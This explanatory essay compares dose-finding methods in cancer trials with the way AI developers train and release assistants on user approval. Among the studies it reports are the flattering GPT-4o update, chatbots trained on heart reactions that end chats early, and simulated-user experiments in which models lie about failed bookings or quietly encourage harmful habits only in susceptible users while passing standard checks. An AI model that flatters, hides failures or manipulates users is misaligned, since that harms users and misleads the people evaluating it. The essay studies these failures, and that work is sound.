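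Frequent updates let a developer correct obvious problems quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update within days in 2025. But a developer may treat early approval as the final result. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that ratings collected during a conversation can mislead when the consequences come later. Frequent updates also make the cause of slow harm harder to find, because a user who runs into trouble after a month may have used 30 versions.

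### Dependence after four weeks

The best evidence of slow effects on users comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted the internal activity of a language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and keen to form a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to these versions for five- to ten-minute conversations every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation.

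In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. Sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues classed people as showing signs of dependency if this sadness rose while their liking for the AI fell. The relationship-seeking versions led to about one extra case for every 23 users.

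These signs fall well short of a clinical diagnosis, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The relationship-seeking versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. Still, training on first-session ratings would have favoured the versions that produced more signs of dependency. The single conversation had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later, but four weeks with a relationship-seeking version increased it.

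Engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate "dose" of relationship-seeking, so results from the warmest version alone would have understated the effect of a milder one.

Two other studies are less informative about cause. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people in a four-week randomised experiment. Heavier daily use was associated with more loneliness and dependence, but people chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may use it more. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), participants on average reported no dependence, though 22, or 14.8 per cent, had at least one symptom at the end.

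### Loss of skill

Evidence that people lose skills is thinner. The best-known study, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews, followed 19 experienced doctors who began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before they began using it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. But the study was observational, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

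Experiments on learning have had similar results, but they cover short periods and don't show what years of use would do. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers, in which those with AI help understood the code less well and were worse at debugging. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked a simulated assistant for help did worse once it was removed. They chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more.

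### Testing for slow harm

Developers can adapt the trial remedies. Looking ahead suits updates that no late result could count against, such as a fix for a crash. Partial weighting is riskier because dependence and loss of skill probably don't build up evenly, so two weeks without apparent harm may be little evidence that the fourth will be safe.

*RLHS* (2025) tries to avoid the wait by simulating what happens after a user acts on an answer, then collecting feedback based on that outcome. This can expose bad advice that sounded good at the time. But a simulation can include only harms its model can predict. Animal tests of fialuridine had a similar limitation and gave no warning of liver failure. Peltz and Glenn later reproduced the damage in mice with human liver cells, in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*.

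A more dependable approach is to keep a randomly chosen group of users on one fixed version for a month and compare them with users who get every update. If the true rates of signs of dependency were 21 per cent in one group and 25 per cent in the other, roughly the difference Kirk and colleagues found, a trial with about 1,700 people in each group would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If 30 daily updates contributed equally to that difference, detecting the effect of a single update with the same reliability would take more than a million people in each group. A developer who compares each version only with the previous day's could therefore approve all 30 updates and miss their combined effect.

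## Deciding what counts as harm and benefit

Watching for late harm helps only if someone has decided which harms to count. A trial's protocol specifies these harms before the first patient is treated, but doctors sometimes change their minds once they see what a drug does.

### A trial designed five times

Thall describes a trial that added gemcitabine, a cancer drug, to the two drugs patients already received before a stem cell transplant. The team chose doses using the continual reassessment method, with a target toxicity rate of 10 per cent. At first, toxicity meant life-threatening or fatal damage to a vital organ within 30 days of the transplant. Severe mouth sores and skin reactions did not count if treatment could clear them within two weeks.

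By that definition, none of the first 24 patients had a toxicity. The lead investigator then spread the same total dose over three days instead of two, and the first few patients on the new schedule had severe skin reactions. The team suspended enrolment, went back to two days and added more dose levels. By the time 28 patients with donated cells had completed follow-up, the doctors were worried about sores and skin reactions at the higher doses. They widened the definition of toxicity to include these and raised the target to 15 per cent, and the recommended dose fell sharply. By Thall's count, the team designed the trial five times, and an ethics board had to approve each change.

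The higher target alone would have allowed higher doses, so the fall came from the new definition. Suppose that at some dose 5 per cent of patients suffer organ damage and another 20 per cent have severe sores or skin reactions. The first definition counts only the organ damage, so the toxicity rate is 5 per cent, below the target of 10, and the method raises the dose. The second also counts the sores and skin reactions, which brings the rate to 25 per cent, above the target of 15, so the method lowers the dose.

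The doctors had known about these reactions from the start and judged them acceptable, but they reconsidered after seeing patients go through them. Enrolling more patients under the first definition would not have corrected the dose, because the calculation would still have counted the sores as harmless.

Even the wider definition left out most of the trial's purpose. The doctors wanted to reduce graft-versus-host disease, in which donated immune cells attack the patient's body. They also wanted more transplants to take and more patients to survive at least 100 days, but none of these three outcomes affected the choice of dose.

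### The highest tolerated dose as a proxy

The maximum tolerated dose is a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for what people want, which is the dose that does patients the most good. It works as long as a drug's effect on the tumour rises with its toxicity. But many newer cancer drugs target one particular molecule. Once such a drug has blocked nearly all of its target, as in the Rennes trial, a higher dose adds little benefit but can still cause side effects elsewhere in the body.

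In 2021 the FDA launched *Project Optimus* to change how companies choose cancer drug doses. According to the FDA's page on the project, patients may take targeted drugs for longer than older ones, so a poorly chosen dose can cause lasting harm or make them stop taking a drug that was helping. Shah, in *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products*, lists the weaknesses of the traditional approach, which tests each dose on only a few patients, follows them briefly and pays little attention to side effects that aren't severe enough to limit the dose.

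The programme's main document is the FDA's guidance *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024), completed that August. It recommends comparing several doses in a randomised trial before approval, and counting milder symptoms that make a drug hard to keep taking. The FDA (2024) said when announcing it that large numbers of patients may otherwise receive a poor dose, and that comparing doses becomes harder once a drug is on sale. According to Zettler's *FDA Finalizes Guidance On Dose Optimization For Oncology Therapies* (2024), the FDA can also halt a trial if it thinks the evidence for the chosen doses is too weak.

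Practice had been slow to change. Zettler reports that about two thirds of the 67 new cancer drugs approved between 2018 and 2023 had used the 3+3 rule in their first trials. The FDA was increasingly requiring companies to study lower doses after approval. These orders rose from 18 per cent of its dosing-related requirements for new cancer drugs in 2012 to 2015 to 71 per cent in 2020 to 2022.

### Sotorasib at 960 and 240 mg

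Sotorasib, made by Amgen, treats lung cancers with a particular mutation in the KRAS gene. Its first trial tested 180, 360, 720 and 960 mg a day. According to *Drugging KRAS*, no patient had a dose-limiting toxicity at any of these doses, and the company chose the highest for further testing. Tumours had also shrunk at lower doses. The FDA approved 960 mg provisionally in May 2021 and required Amgen to compare it with a lower dose.

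The comparison included 209 patients. The figures below come from *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents* and Strohbehn, Lichter and Ratain's *Sotorasib, the Poster Child for Project Optimus*.

| | 960 mg | 240 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose tumours responded | 32.7% | 24.8% |
| Median survival | 13.0 months | 11.7 months |
| Patients with severe side effects from the drug | 35.6% | 19.2% |
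| Patients who had the dose reduced or interrupted | 39.4% | 22.1% |
| Patients who stopped treatment | 12.5% | 9.6% |

Amgen's *LUMAKRAS® (sotorasib) Dose Comparison Study Results* argues from these results that 960 mg has a better balance of benefit and risk than 240 mg, citing its higher response rate and longer survival. Strohbehn and colleagues reply that none of the differences in benefit was statistically significant. With about 105 patients in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in response rate runs from about 4 percentage points in favour of 240 mg to 20 in favour of 960 mg. The interval for severe side effects runs from about 4 to 28 more patients in every hundred at the higher dose. The trial therefore shows clearly that 960 mg causes more harm, but not whether it has more benefit.

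Blood tests make a real benefit from the 960 mg dose unlikely. The gut can absorb only so much sotorasib, and patients on 180 mg have about as much in their blood as patients on 960 mg. In a later trial in colon cancer, blood levels at 240 mg and 960 mg were again indistinguishable. Most of the extra drug seems to pass through the gut, where it can still cause diarrhoea.

Money is also at stake, because the drug's list price is about $21,000 a month and a month's supply at 960 mg would last four months at 240 mg. The critics have interests of their own, since all three are directors of a group that campaigns for better dosing.

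In December 2023 the FDA refused full approval to sotorasib, the drug that did most to prompt the reform, because of problems with a trial other than the dose comparison. But the agency accepted that Amgen had met the requirement to compare doses, as Amgen (2023) announced, and the original dose of 960 mg has so far stayed on the label. Amgen has until February 2028 to complete another trial to support full approval.

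Shah gives an easier case, a lung cancer trial of trastuzumab deruxtecan. Tumours responded in 58 per cent of patients on 5.4 mg per kilogram and 43 per cent of those on 6.4 mg. Lung inflammation, which can be dangerous, affected 6 per cent of patients on the lower dose and 14 per cent on the higher. The response figures come from only 80 patients, so the lower dose may not work better, but there was no sign that the higher dose did.

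### Putting benefit and toxicity on one scale

If the difference in response to sotorasib were real, choosing a dose would mean weighing it against the side effects. In every hundred patients, 960 mg would produce about 8 more responses than 240 mg and 16 more cases of severe side effects. Someone should prefer 960 mg if they would accept more than about 2.1 extra cases for each extra response, and 240 mg if they would accept fewer. Data on the drug can't determine how many extra cases a person would accept.

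Some designs make the trade explicit and use it to choose doses during the trial. Thall describes one called EffTox, which works as follows.

1. The physician sets the lowest acceptable response rate and the highest acceptable toxicity rate.
2. The physician names several pairs of rates that seem equally good, such as a 30 per cent response rate with no toxicity and a 50 per cent response rate with 20 per cent toxicity. The statistician draws a curve through them.
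3. After each group of patients, the team rules out any dose that very probably breaks one of the limits.
4. It scores the remaining doses against the curve and gives the next group the one with the highest score. If no dose remains, the trial stops.

A dose's score is

exp(−d / c)

Here d is the distance on a graph between the dose's estimated rates and the ideal of 100 per cent response with no toxicity, and c is the distance from the ideal to the physician's curve along the straight line through the dose. Every dose on the curve has the same score, and doses closer to the ideal score higher. If the curve is a straight line, the score ranks doses by a single exchange rate, like the 2.1 for sotorasib.

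The limits in the third step are loose. With a typical setting, a dose stays in the trial if there is at least a 10 per cent chance that its response rate is high enough and at least a 10 per cent chance that its toxicity rate is low enough. Thall explains that requiring an 80 per cent chance would stop nearly every trial after a handful of patients, because data from so few patients cannot show that any dose is good.

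A simpler score would be the chance of the best outcome, a response without toxicity, but this can mislead. In Thall's example, two treatments each give 20 per cent of patients a response without toxicity, and each is toxic in half of patients. Another 20 per cent of patients respond with toxicity on the first treatment, compared with 5 per cent on the second, so the total response rates are 40 and 25 per cent. The two treatments get the same simple score, although most very ill patients would surely want the first.

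In EffTox, the physician supplies the values. The design can also allow for differences between patients. In a leukaemia version, physicians set separate limits for several typical patients, who differed in age and disease genetics, and the limits for everyone else were calculated from these. Two patients arriving on the same day could then get different doses. But two patients of the same age with the same disease would be treated alike, even if one would accept a lot of toxicity for a small chance of remission and the other would not.

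Patients could supply the values themselves, and an assistant's users could do the same by rating what it does. In an AI system, though, the ratings can also influence the system that collects them.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT by scoring their answers on several scales, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjusting the models to produce higher-scoring answers. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The fullest account of the update is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

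The update added a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked helpful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check.

A small shift in weights can make a flattering answer outscore a frank one. Suppose the frank answer scores 8 on the main scale and 5 with users, and the flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user ratings count for 30 per cent of the total, the frank answer wins 7.1 to 6.9. At 40 per cent, the flattering one wins 7.2 to 6.8.

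OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. None of the tests measured flattery, so the company had no figures to weigh against the good results, and it went ahead with the release.

The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. Its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company has since said it will test for flattery before each release, and will block a release over bad behaviour even when user tests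 look good.

The testers were in much the same position as the transplant doctors, who saw sores that their definition of toxicity left out. The doctors changed their definition, but OpenAI changed its tests only after the release. More trial users would not have helped, because those users were giving the model the approval that its training had rewarded.

### Training on hearts

Research at Meta shows the same thing on a smaller scale, with better measurements. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a chatbot to earn "love" reactions, the heart symbols users can attach to a reply. The training also rewarded helpfulness and safety. They then gave each version to randomly chosen users and collected at least a million prompts per version.

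| Weight on hearts in training | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to send hearts at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model trained most heavily on hearts began saying goodbye to people who had not finished chatting, sometimes in every message. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

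Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28 per cent rise means about 28 more hearts in every 100,000 replies. That is a small gain for a 16 per cent drop in helpfulness.

Han and colleagues had chosen hearts with some care. People who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. Their model also predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which real users gave hearts. But hearts became a less reliable sign of usefulness once they were used for training. The maximum tolerated dose, by contrast, stopped matching the best dose because the drugs changed, not because of anything done in the trials.

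Another Meta team relied less on users' reactions, which it found too noisy to be the main training signal, and mostly used the judgments of trained annotators. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the team's model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased how much people used the product. The scoring model rated the remaining version's replies better than the old version's 71 per cent of the time on conversations from real users, well above the usual 50 to 65, but users chatted slightly less. The team now treats any figure above 65 per cent as a warning.

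That is a useful check on whether a score still predicts engagement, but it doesn't show whether more engagement is good for people. The tests behind each release also lasted seven days, which is too short to detect harms that develop slowly over a month of use.

### Picking out the users who can be swayed

Hearts and flattery are fairly mild failures. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for worse ones by training small language models on approval from users simulated by other language models.

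In one setting, an assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant said the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

Ordinary user testing would favour an assistant that hides its failures, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one booking in ten fails, and users approve of 90 per cent of the bookings they believe succeeded but only 20 per cent of those they know failed. An honest assistant would get approval for 83 per cent of its bookings, compared with 90 per cent for one that hides every failure.

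In another setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist, and some approved when it encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2 per cent of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from information about their character and to encourage harmful habits only in them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. At that rate, a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

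Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to stop the behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model replaced the lie with gentler attempts to put the user off travelling, which are harder to catch.

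These experiments used only simulated users, who were instructed to approve of harmful advice. The results show what training on approval can produce if some users give it for the wrong reasons, but not how common such users are. The case of GPT-4o suggests that at least the milder version happens with real people.

### Learning from live reactions

Developers have good reasons to learn from users anyway. Reactions are free to collect, and they come from the people the system is meant to serve. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) presents software that keeps training a personal agent on its user's replies and corrections while the agent is in use. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains models on users' follow-up messages, which may point out a mistake, and reports better results on standard tests. That is encouraging, but standard tests missed the manipulation in the experiments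 by Williams and colleagues.

The most informative recent experiment is in *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026). For periods of two weeks to a year, a small model did 30 tasks a day for simulated users and retrained itself every night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. The experiment varied how the system decided which attempts had gone well.

When the model judged its own work, it improved for a while and then got worse. A separate program that read users' reactions mistook polite remarks, such as thanks from someone who had given up, for success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs did nearly as well as a model trained on the true outcomes. They then got worse because clear verdicts were too rare to provide enough training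 data.

All of this came from a shopping task, where users could see what they had bought. In a customer-service task, they could not see whether the agent had changed their records correctly. The program read their reactions accurately, but 80 per cent of the examples the model learned from were failures that the customer had thanked it for. These users were also simulated, but the problem doesn't depend on how they behave, because someone who can't see the result has no information about it to give.

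Other evidence suggests that human approval is a better guide than these cases imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between pairs of answers. People leaned only weakly towards the more agreeable answer, and often did so when the user was right.

The preference for agreeable answers depended heavily on who was choosing. When someone had made an unfounded moral claim or misjudged a personal dispute, voters on a public website favored the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. People recruited from five countries for a study of their values favored the less agreeable answer by 2 points. The website's voters were mostly judging replies to their own messages, while the recruited group may have been thinking more about what a good answer would be. The lesson for developers is similar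 to the one from EffTox, that the result depends on who supplies the values and how the question is asked.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect after training. When they put a profile of the user before the question, 14 models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often. An assistant given more information about its user may therefore be less truthful with them.

### A liver cannot be flattered

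A patient may understate nausea out of politeness or fear of losing a place in the trial, but those motives don't affect how the patient's liver responds to the drug. Doctors can misread a blood test, as they did in the fialuridine trial, but their hopes don't make a higher dose safer, and one patient's results don't change how the next patient's liver responds.

An assistant's evidence comes largely from what its users say, and its own behaviour affects what they say. It can hide a failure, as in the booking task, or word an answer so that people like it more than they should. Developers can partly guard against this by checking facts without asking the user, such as whether the booking exists or whether the deleted file was the only copy. Such checks work for the parts of harm and benefit that leave evidence other than the user's opinion.

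The harder case is an assistant that changes what its user wants. In the assistance game, θ stood for the person's hidden intent, and it stayed fixed while the machine learned about it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let θ change over time, partly in response to the machine. If m is the machine's action at each step, and we leave out the state of the world, one natural goal is to maximise

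R(m₁; θ₁) + R(m₂; θ₂) + R(m₃; θ₃) + …

so that the person judges each action by the wishes they have at the time. Recommendation systems that maximise clicks do roughly this.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes them at first, so the first step scores −100, but they turn him into a believer, and each later step scores 100. The total over three steps is 100, which is better than leaving him alone. A system that plans far enough ahead will therefore always convert him, and Bob will say afterwards that he is glad.

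Judging everything by Bob's original wishes, θ₁, doesn't work if Bob starts out as a believer, because the system will feed him conspiracy theories forever and give him no help in thinking his way out. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals, including one meant to reward influence only when it is clearly desirable. All eight have flaws. Some lead to influence that people would object to, and others are so cautious that in many situations the best action is to do nothing. Having the system plan over a shorter period removes some incentives to influence people but can create others.

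We also cannot use the mathematics to distinguish bad influence from good. If the system were teaching Bob to enjoy exercise instead, the numbers could be the same, but most people would be pleased for him. Telling good influence from bad takes a judgment about Bob's life that is in neither his first wishes nor his second. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, because even without a theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends whose wishes change.

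The transplant doctors also changed their minds, but the drug had not manipulated them. They had seen the sores for themselves, and no training process reinforced the drug's effect on their decision, whereas training an assistant on approval reinforces whatever it did to change its user's mind. Developers therefore have good reason to leave approval out of the reward where an assistant could alter the wishes behind it, as in companionship or political conversation, and to rely on it more for matters like the format of a report.

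Developers can find out whether an assistant is changing people, as Kirk and colleagues did for interest in AI companionship. Such a comparison can measure the change, but someone still has to decide whether it counts as a harm.

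## Approval, fixed rules and outside checks

Before the first patient joins a dose-finding trial, the people who run the calculation have to write down what counts as harm and how much of it to risk, and an ethics committee has to approve those rules. Each patient has to agree to take part, and the doctors can refuse a dose that the model recommends. AI developers mostly make the equivalent decisions themselves.

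### What a protocol fixes

A protocol for the continual reassessment method sets out the doses, the target toxicity rate, the skeleton, the size of each group and the rule for choosing the next dose. It also needs stopping rules. According to Wheeler and colleagues, a team may stop the trial early if even the lowest dose looks too toxic, if even the highest looks far less toxic than the target rate, or if more patients are unlikely to change the answer.

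The numbers in these rules can look odd. Viola was a trial of two drugs for people whose leukaemia had come back after a transplant. Its team planned to stop the trial if there was more than a 72 per cent chance that the toxicity rate at the lowest dose was at least 10 per cent above the target. They worked backwards to 72 per cent from the doctors' wish to stop after an unexpected number of toxicities at that dose.

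The Viola team also worked out in advance which dose the design would choose after each possible set of results in the next few groups. A group of three patients can have zero, one, two or three toxicities, so three groups give 64 possible sequences. Doctors who can't check the mathematics can still read such a list and object to a dose in it.

The ethics committee approves the rule that determines the doses, so investigators can change the dose every few weeks without seeking approval again. A change to the rule itself, such as the transplant team's wider definition of toxicity, needs new approval.

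Patients must also give informed consent, which means they learn the trial's purpose and known risks before they join and may leave at any time. They need to hear about new risks found during the trial too, which did not happen in Rennes.

### Simulating the trial first

Before the trial starts, a statistician simulates it thousands of times to find its operating characteristics, meaning how often the design leads to errors or harm under many different assumptions about the drug's true effects. Wheeler and colleagues recommend simulating a scenario for each dose in which that dose is the right one, plus one in which every dose is too toxic and one in which every dose is too low. They also suggest including unlikely but extreme cases, such as a drug that seems harmless at several dose levels and is then very toxic at the next.

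The results should include how often the design picks each dose, how many patients receive it and how many have toxicities. The team should run the 3+3 rule on the same scenarios for comparison. The report goes to the ethics committee and sometimes to a regulator. Such a simulation might have exposed the awkward skeleton in the Neuenschwander trial.

### Doctors who overrule the model

Clinicians can overrule the recommendations of a model-based design, but some avoid these designs because they fear they could not. Wheeler and colleagues describe a trial of ssHHT, a leukaemia drug, in which the first three patients received 0.5 mg per square metre a day without a dose-limiting toxicity. The model then recommended 6 mg, the highest of the five doses and 12 times the first. The investigators gave 3 mg instead, and one of the next three patients had a toxicity. The final recommended dose was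 5 mg, at which four of 12 patients had toxicities, matching the target of 33 per cent. The final estimate of the risk of toxicity at 6 mg was 53 per cent, so the investigators were probably right to refuse that dose.

Doctors can also push the dose up. In a trial of rViscumin, a drug for solid tumours, patient 11 had severe weakness at 4,000 ng per kilogram, and the team counted it as a dose-limiting toxicity. Patient 26 then had one at 4,800 ng. The safety committee decided that patient 11's reaction should not count because it had cleared up the same day, and gave patient 27 a dose of 5,600 ng.

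A coherence rule would have forbidden that increase because it came immediately after a toxicity. The trial went on to recommend 5,600 ng, with an estimated toxicity rate of 16 per cent (95 per cent interval 6 to 44). The committee may have had good medical reasons, but it changed what counted as harm after seeing the results, and the change favoured a higher dose.

### Why most trials still use the 3+3 rule

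Model-based designs have spread slowly, from 1.6 per cent of phase I cancer trials published between 1991 and 2006 to 5.4 per cent of those published between 2008 and 2014. The latest review, *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, puts their share at about 10 per cent for 2020 to 2022. The 3+3 rule's share fell from 96.7 per cent in 2007 and 2008 to 74 per cent in 2020 to 2022. The reviews used different methods, and the latest covers only 256 trials, so the trend is clearer than the exact numbers.

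Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, found 722 papers on dose-finding methods from 1990 to September 2025. Roughly 490 (about 68 per cent) proposed a new design or extended an old one, while only about 21 gave guidelines for designing or running a trial.

The case for the newer designs is that they are more accurate. Jaki and colleagues cite a comparison in which 35 per cent of patients received the best dose under the 3+3 rule and 55 per cent under Bayesian designs, a difference of six patients in a trial of 30.

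The case for the 3+3 rule is that everyone involved, including the patients, can understand it. A model-based design takes more time and money to set up, and many practitioners see it as a black box. Their worry is reasonable, because people catch mistakes more easily in a rule they understand.

However, people can easily follow a rule without knowing its error rates. A doctor may have used the 3+3 rule for years without knowing how often it moves up from a dose that harms half of patients. Simulations would show this for any design, simple or complicated.

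### The FDA's refusal in 2012

In June 2012 the FDA reviewed a protocol for OVI-117, a drug for advanced solid tumours. The trial was to treat 30 patients using escalation with overdose control, which caps the probability that the next dose is too high. It could choose any dose between 130 and 3,500 mg per square metre of body surface. The FDA objected, according to Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues (2015), in *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration*, and asked for these changes:

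1. State in advance how much of the drug patients will receive at each dose level.
2. Treat one patient per level only until someone has a moderate side effect that the drug may have caused, then at least three.
3. Never more than double the dose, and after the first moderate side effect raise it by no more than 50 per cent.
4. Do not raise the dose if a third or more of the patients at a level have dose-limiting toxicities, "even if the model recommends it".

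Rogatko and colleagues say the FDA forced the team to adopt accelerated titration, a variant of the 3+3 rule. In this design, doctors treat one patient at a time at rapidly rising doses until the first moderate side effect, then treat groups of three and raise the dose in smaller steps. The FDA had previously accepted trials that used overdose control with one patient per dose and no fixed dose levels.

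The agency's limits on increases were sensible. The ban on more than doubling the dose would have blocked the jumps from 10 to 25 mg in the Neuenschwander trial and from 20 to 50 mg in Rennes. The fourth condition would have blocked the 40 mg dose that the Neuenschwander model recommended after two toxicities. But a team can add all of these limits to a model-based design, so they don't by themselves justify giving up the model.

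Rogatko and colleagues responded with a simulation study comparing two versions of escalation with overdose control to six versions of accelerated titration. Rogatko helped to invent overdose control, and Tighiouart, one of his three co-authors, has developed it further. They ran 1,000 trials of each version in nine main scenarios. Overdose control gave more patients a dose within 15 per cent of the tolerated dose in every scenario, and it usually estimated the tolerated dose more accurately.

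The evidence on safety is weaker than the paper's title suggests. On average, 22.8 per cent of patients had a dose-limiting toxicity under accelerated titration, whereas overdose control usually came close to its target of 33 per cent. Accelerated titration was clearly more dangerous only when it started at the highest tolerable dose. The simulation assumed that the first patient would have no reaction, so the second always got an overdose in these cases, and nearly half of patients had toxicities. Overdose control always started at the lowest dose in the range.

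The two methods also aim for different levels of toxicity. Methods related to the 3+3 rule tend to select doses that are toxic in about 19 to 29 per cent of patients, but the study defined the right dose as one that is toxic in 33 per cent. Some of the patients it counted as underdosed were therefore on doses that would be correct under accelerated titration. Even so, the accelerated trials ranged from about five patients to more than 50, and a trial that stops after five provides very little information.

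### An interval design that the FDA accepted

In December 2021 the FDA declared a different design "fit-for-purpose" for phase I trials. This was the Bayesian optimal interval design, or BOIN, which compares the toxicity rate at the current dose with two cut-offs. To find them, the design considers three possible true rates: the target φ (phi), a lower rate φ₁ at which the dose should go up, and a higher rate φ₂ at which it should go down. By default, φ₁ is 60 per cent of the target and φ₂ is 140 per cent. If all three are equally likely beforehand, the cut-off for going up that gives the fewest wrong decisions is

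log[(1 − φ₁) / (1 − φ)] / log[φ(1 − φ₁) / (φ₁(1 − φ))]

A similar formula with φ₂ gives the cut-off for going down. For a target of 25 per cent, the trial goes up if the observed rate is at most 19.7 per cent and down if it is above 29.8 per cent. The team can turn this into a table before the trial begins:

| Patients treated at this dose | Go up after | Stay after | Go down after |
|---|---|---|---|
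| 3 | 0 toxicities | – | 1 or more |
| 6 | 0 or 1 | – | 2 or more |
| 9 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 or more |

With this target, the design lowers the dose after a single toxicity among the first three patients, whereas the continual reassessment method kept the same dose in the earlier worked example. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, points out that such results can make the design step down repeatedly from the same dose, so protocols often add rules to limit this. Ji helped develop a rival interval design.

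Gao, Fernandes and Klein, in *Statistical Review and Evaluation*, describe three rounds of questions from the FDA to the design's developers, which led to corrections in a derivation that a statistics journal had published in 2015. One problem was that when the three possibilities were not equally likely beforehand, the cut-off for raising the dose could be higher than the cut-off for lowering it, so the same result could call for both. The standard cut-offs in the software did not have this problem.

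In its *Determination Letter*, the FDA accepts only the version of BOIN with equal prior probabilities, and warns that the design may be inaccurate for drug combinations or late toxicities. It also says that BOIN's good results in simulations do not mean other designs did badly. The letter came 21 months after the developers applied.

### The 2026 draft guidance

The FDA set out its expectations more broadly in a draft guidance published in January 2026, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. The draft is not binding, and the agency asked for comments by 13 March.

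A company should fix its prior in the protocol, justify it and show how strongly it affects the results. If the prior draws on earlier studies, the company should also explain which studies it left out and why. After the trial, it should repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors.

The criterion for success usually takes the form

Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the probability required. The company can set c so that a drug with no effect would pass at most 2.5 per cent of the time, the usual standard. If the FDA agrees, it can instead take the probability at face value, so that a result of 98 per cent means a 2 per cent chance that the benefit is too small. This second approach depends on having a prior that people have good reason to believe. A company may also choose its criterion by weighing the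 harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one.

For designs that need simulation, the FDA wants a full report with the computer code and a range of scenarios that the company chose in advance. Some scenarios should have the drug doing worse than the company expects. This matters because even Bartroff and Lai's planning design did much worse when its prior was too optimistic. Companies with complex designs should also compare them with simpler ones.

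The FDA gives dose finding one paragraph. In it, the agency lists the continual reassessment method, BOIN and several other methods, and cites a 2010 paper by Tighiouart and Rogatko on escalation with overdose control, the design refused in 2012. It does not endorse any of them there or advise on how to choose a skeleton or a feasibility bound. It also repeats the point behind Project Optimus, that the highest tolerated dose may be the wrong goal for newer drugs.

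The guidance is mainly about the trials that decide whether a drug works, but cancer researchers mostly use Bayesian methods in other trials. Of the 640 Bayesian cancer trials in *Use of Bayesian approaches in oncology clinical trials*, 263 were phase I and only 23 were confirmatory. Phase I teams can still use the general advice. For example, the FDA notes that a design is more sensitive to its prior when there are few patients, and phase I trials have very few.

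### What AI developers must do

An AI developer mostly decides for itself when to raise the exposure level. For example, OpenAI didn't need outside approval to release the flattering GPT-4o update.

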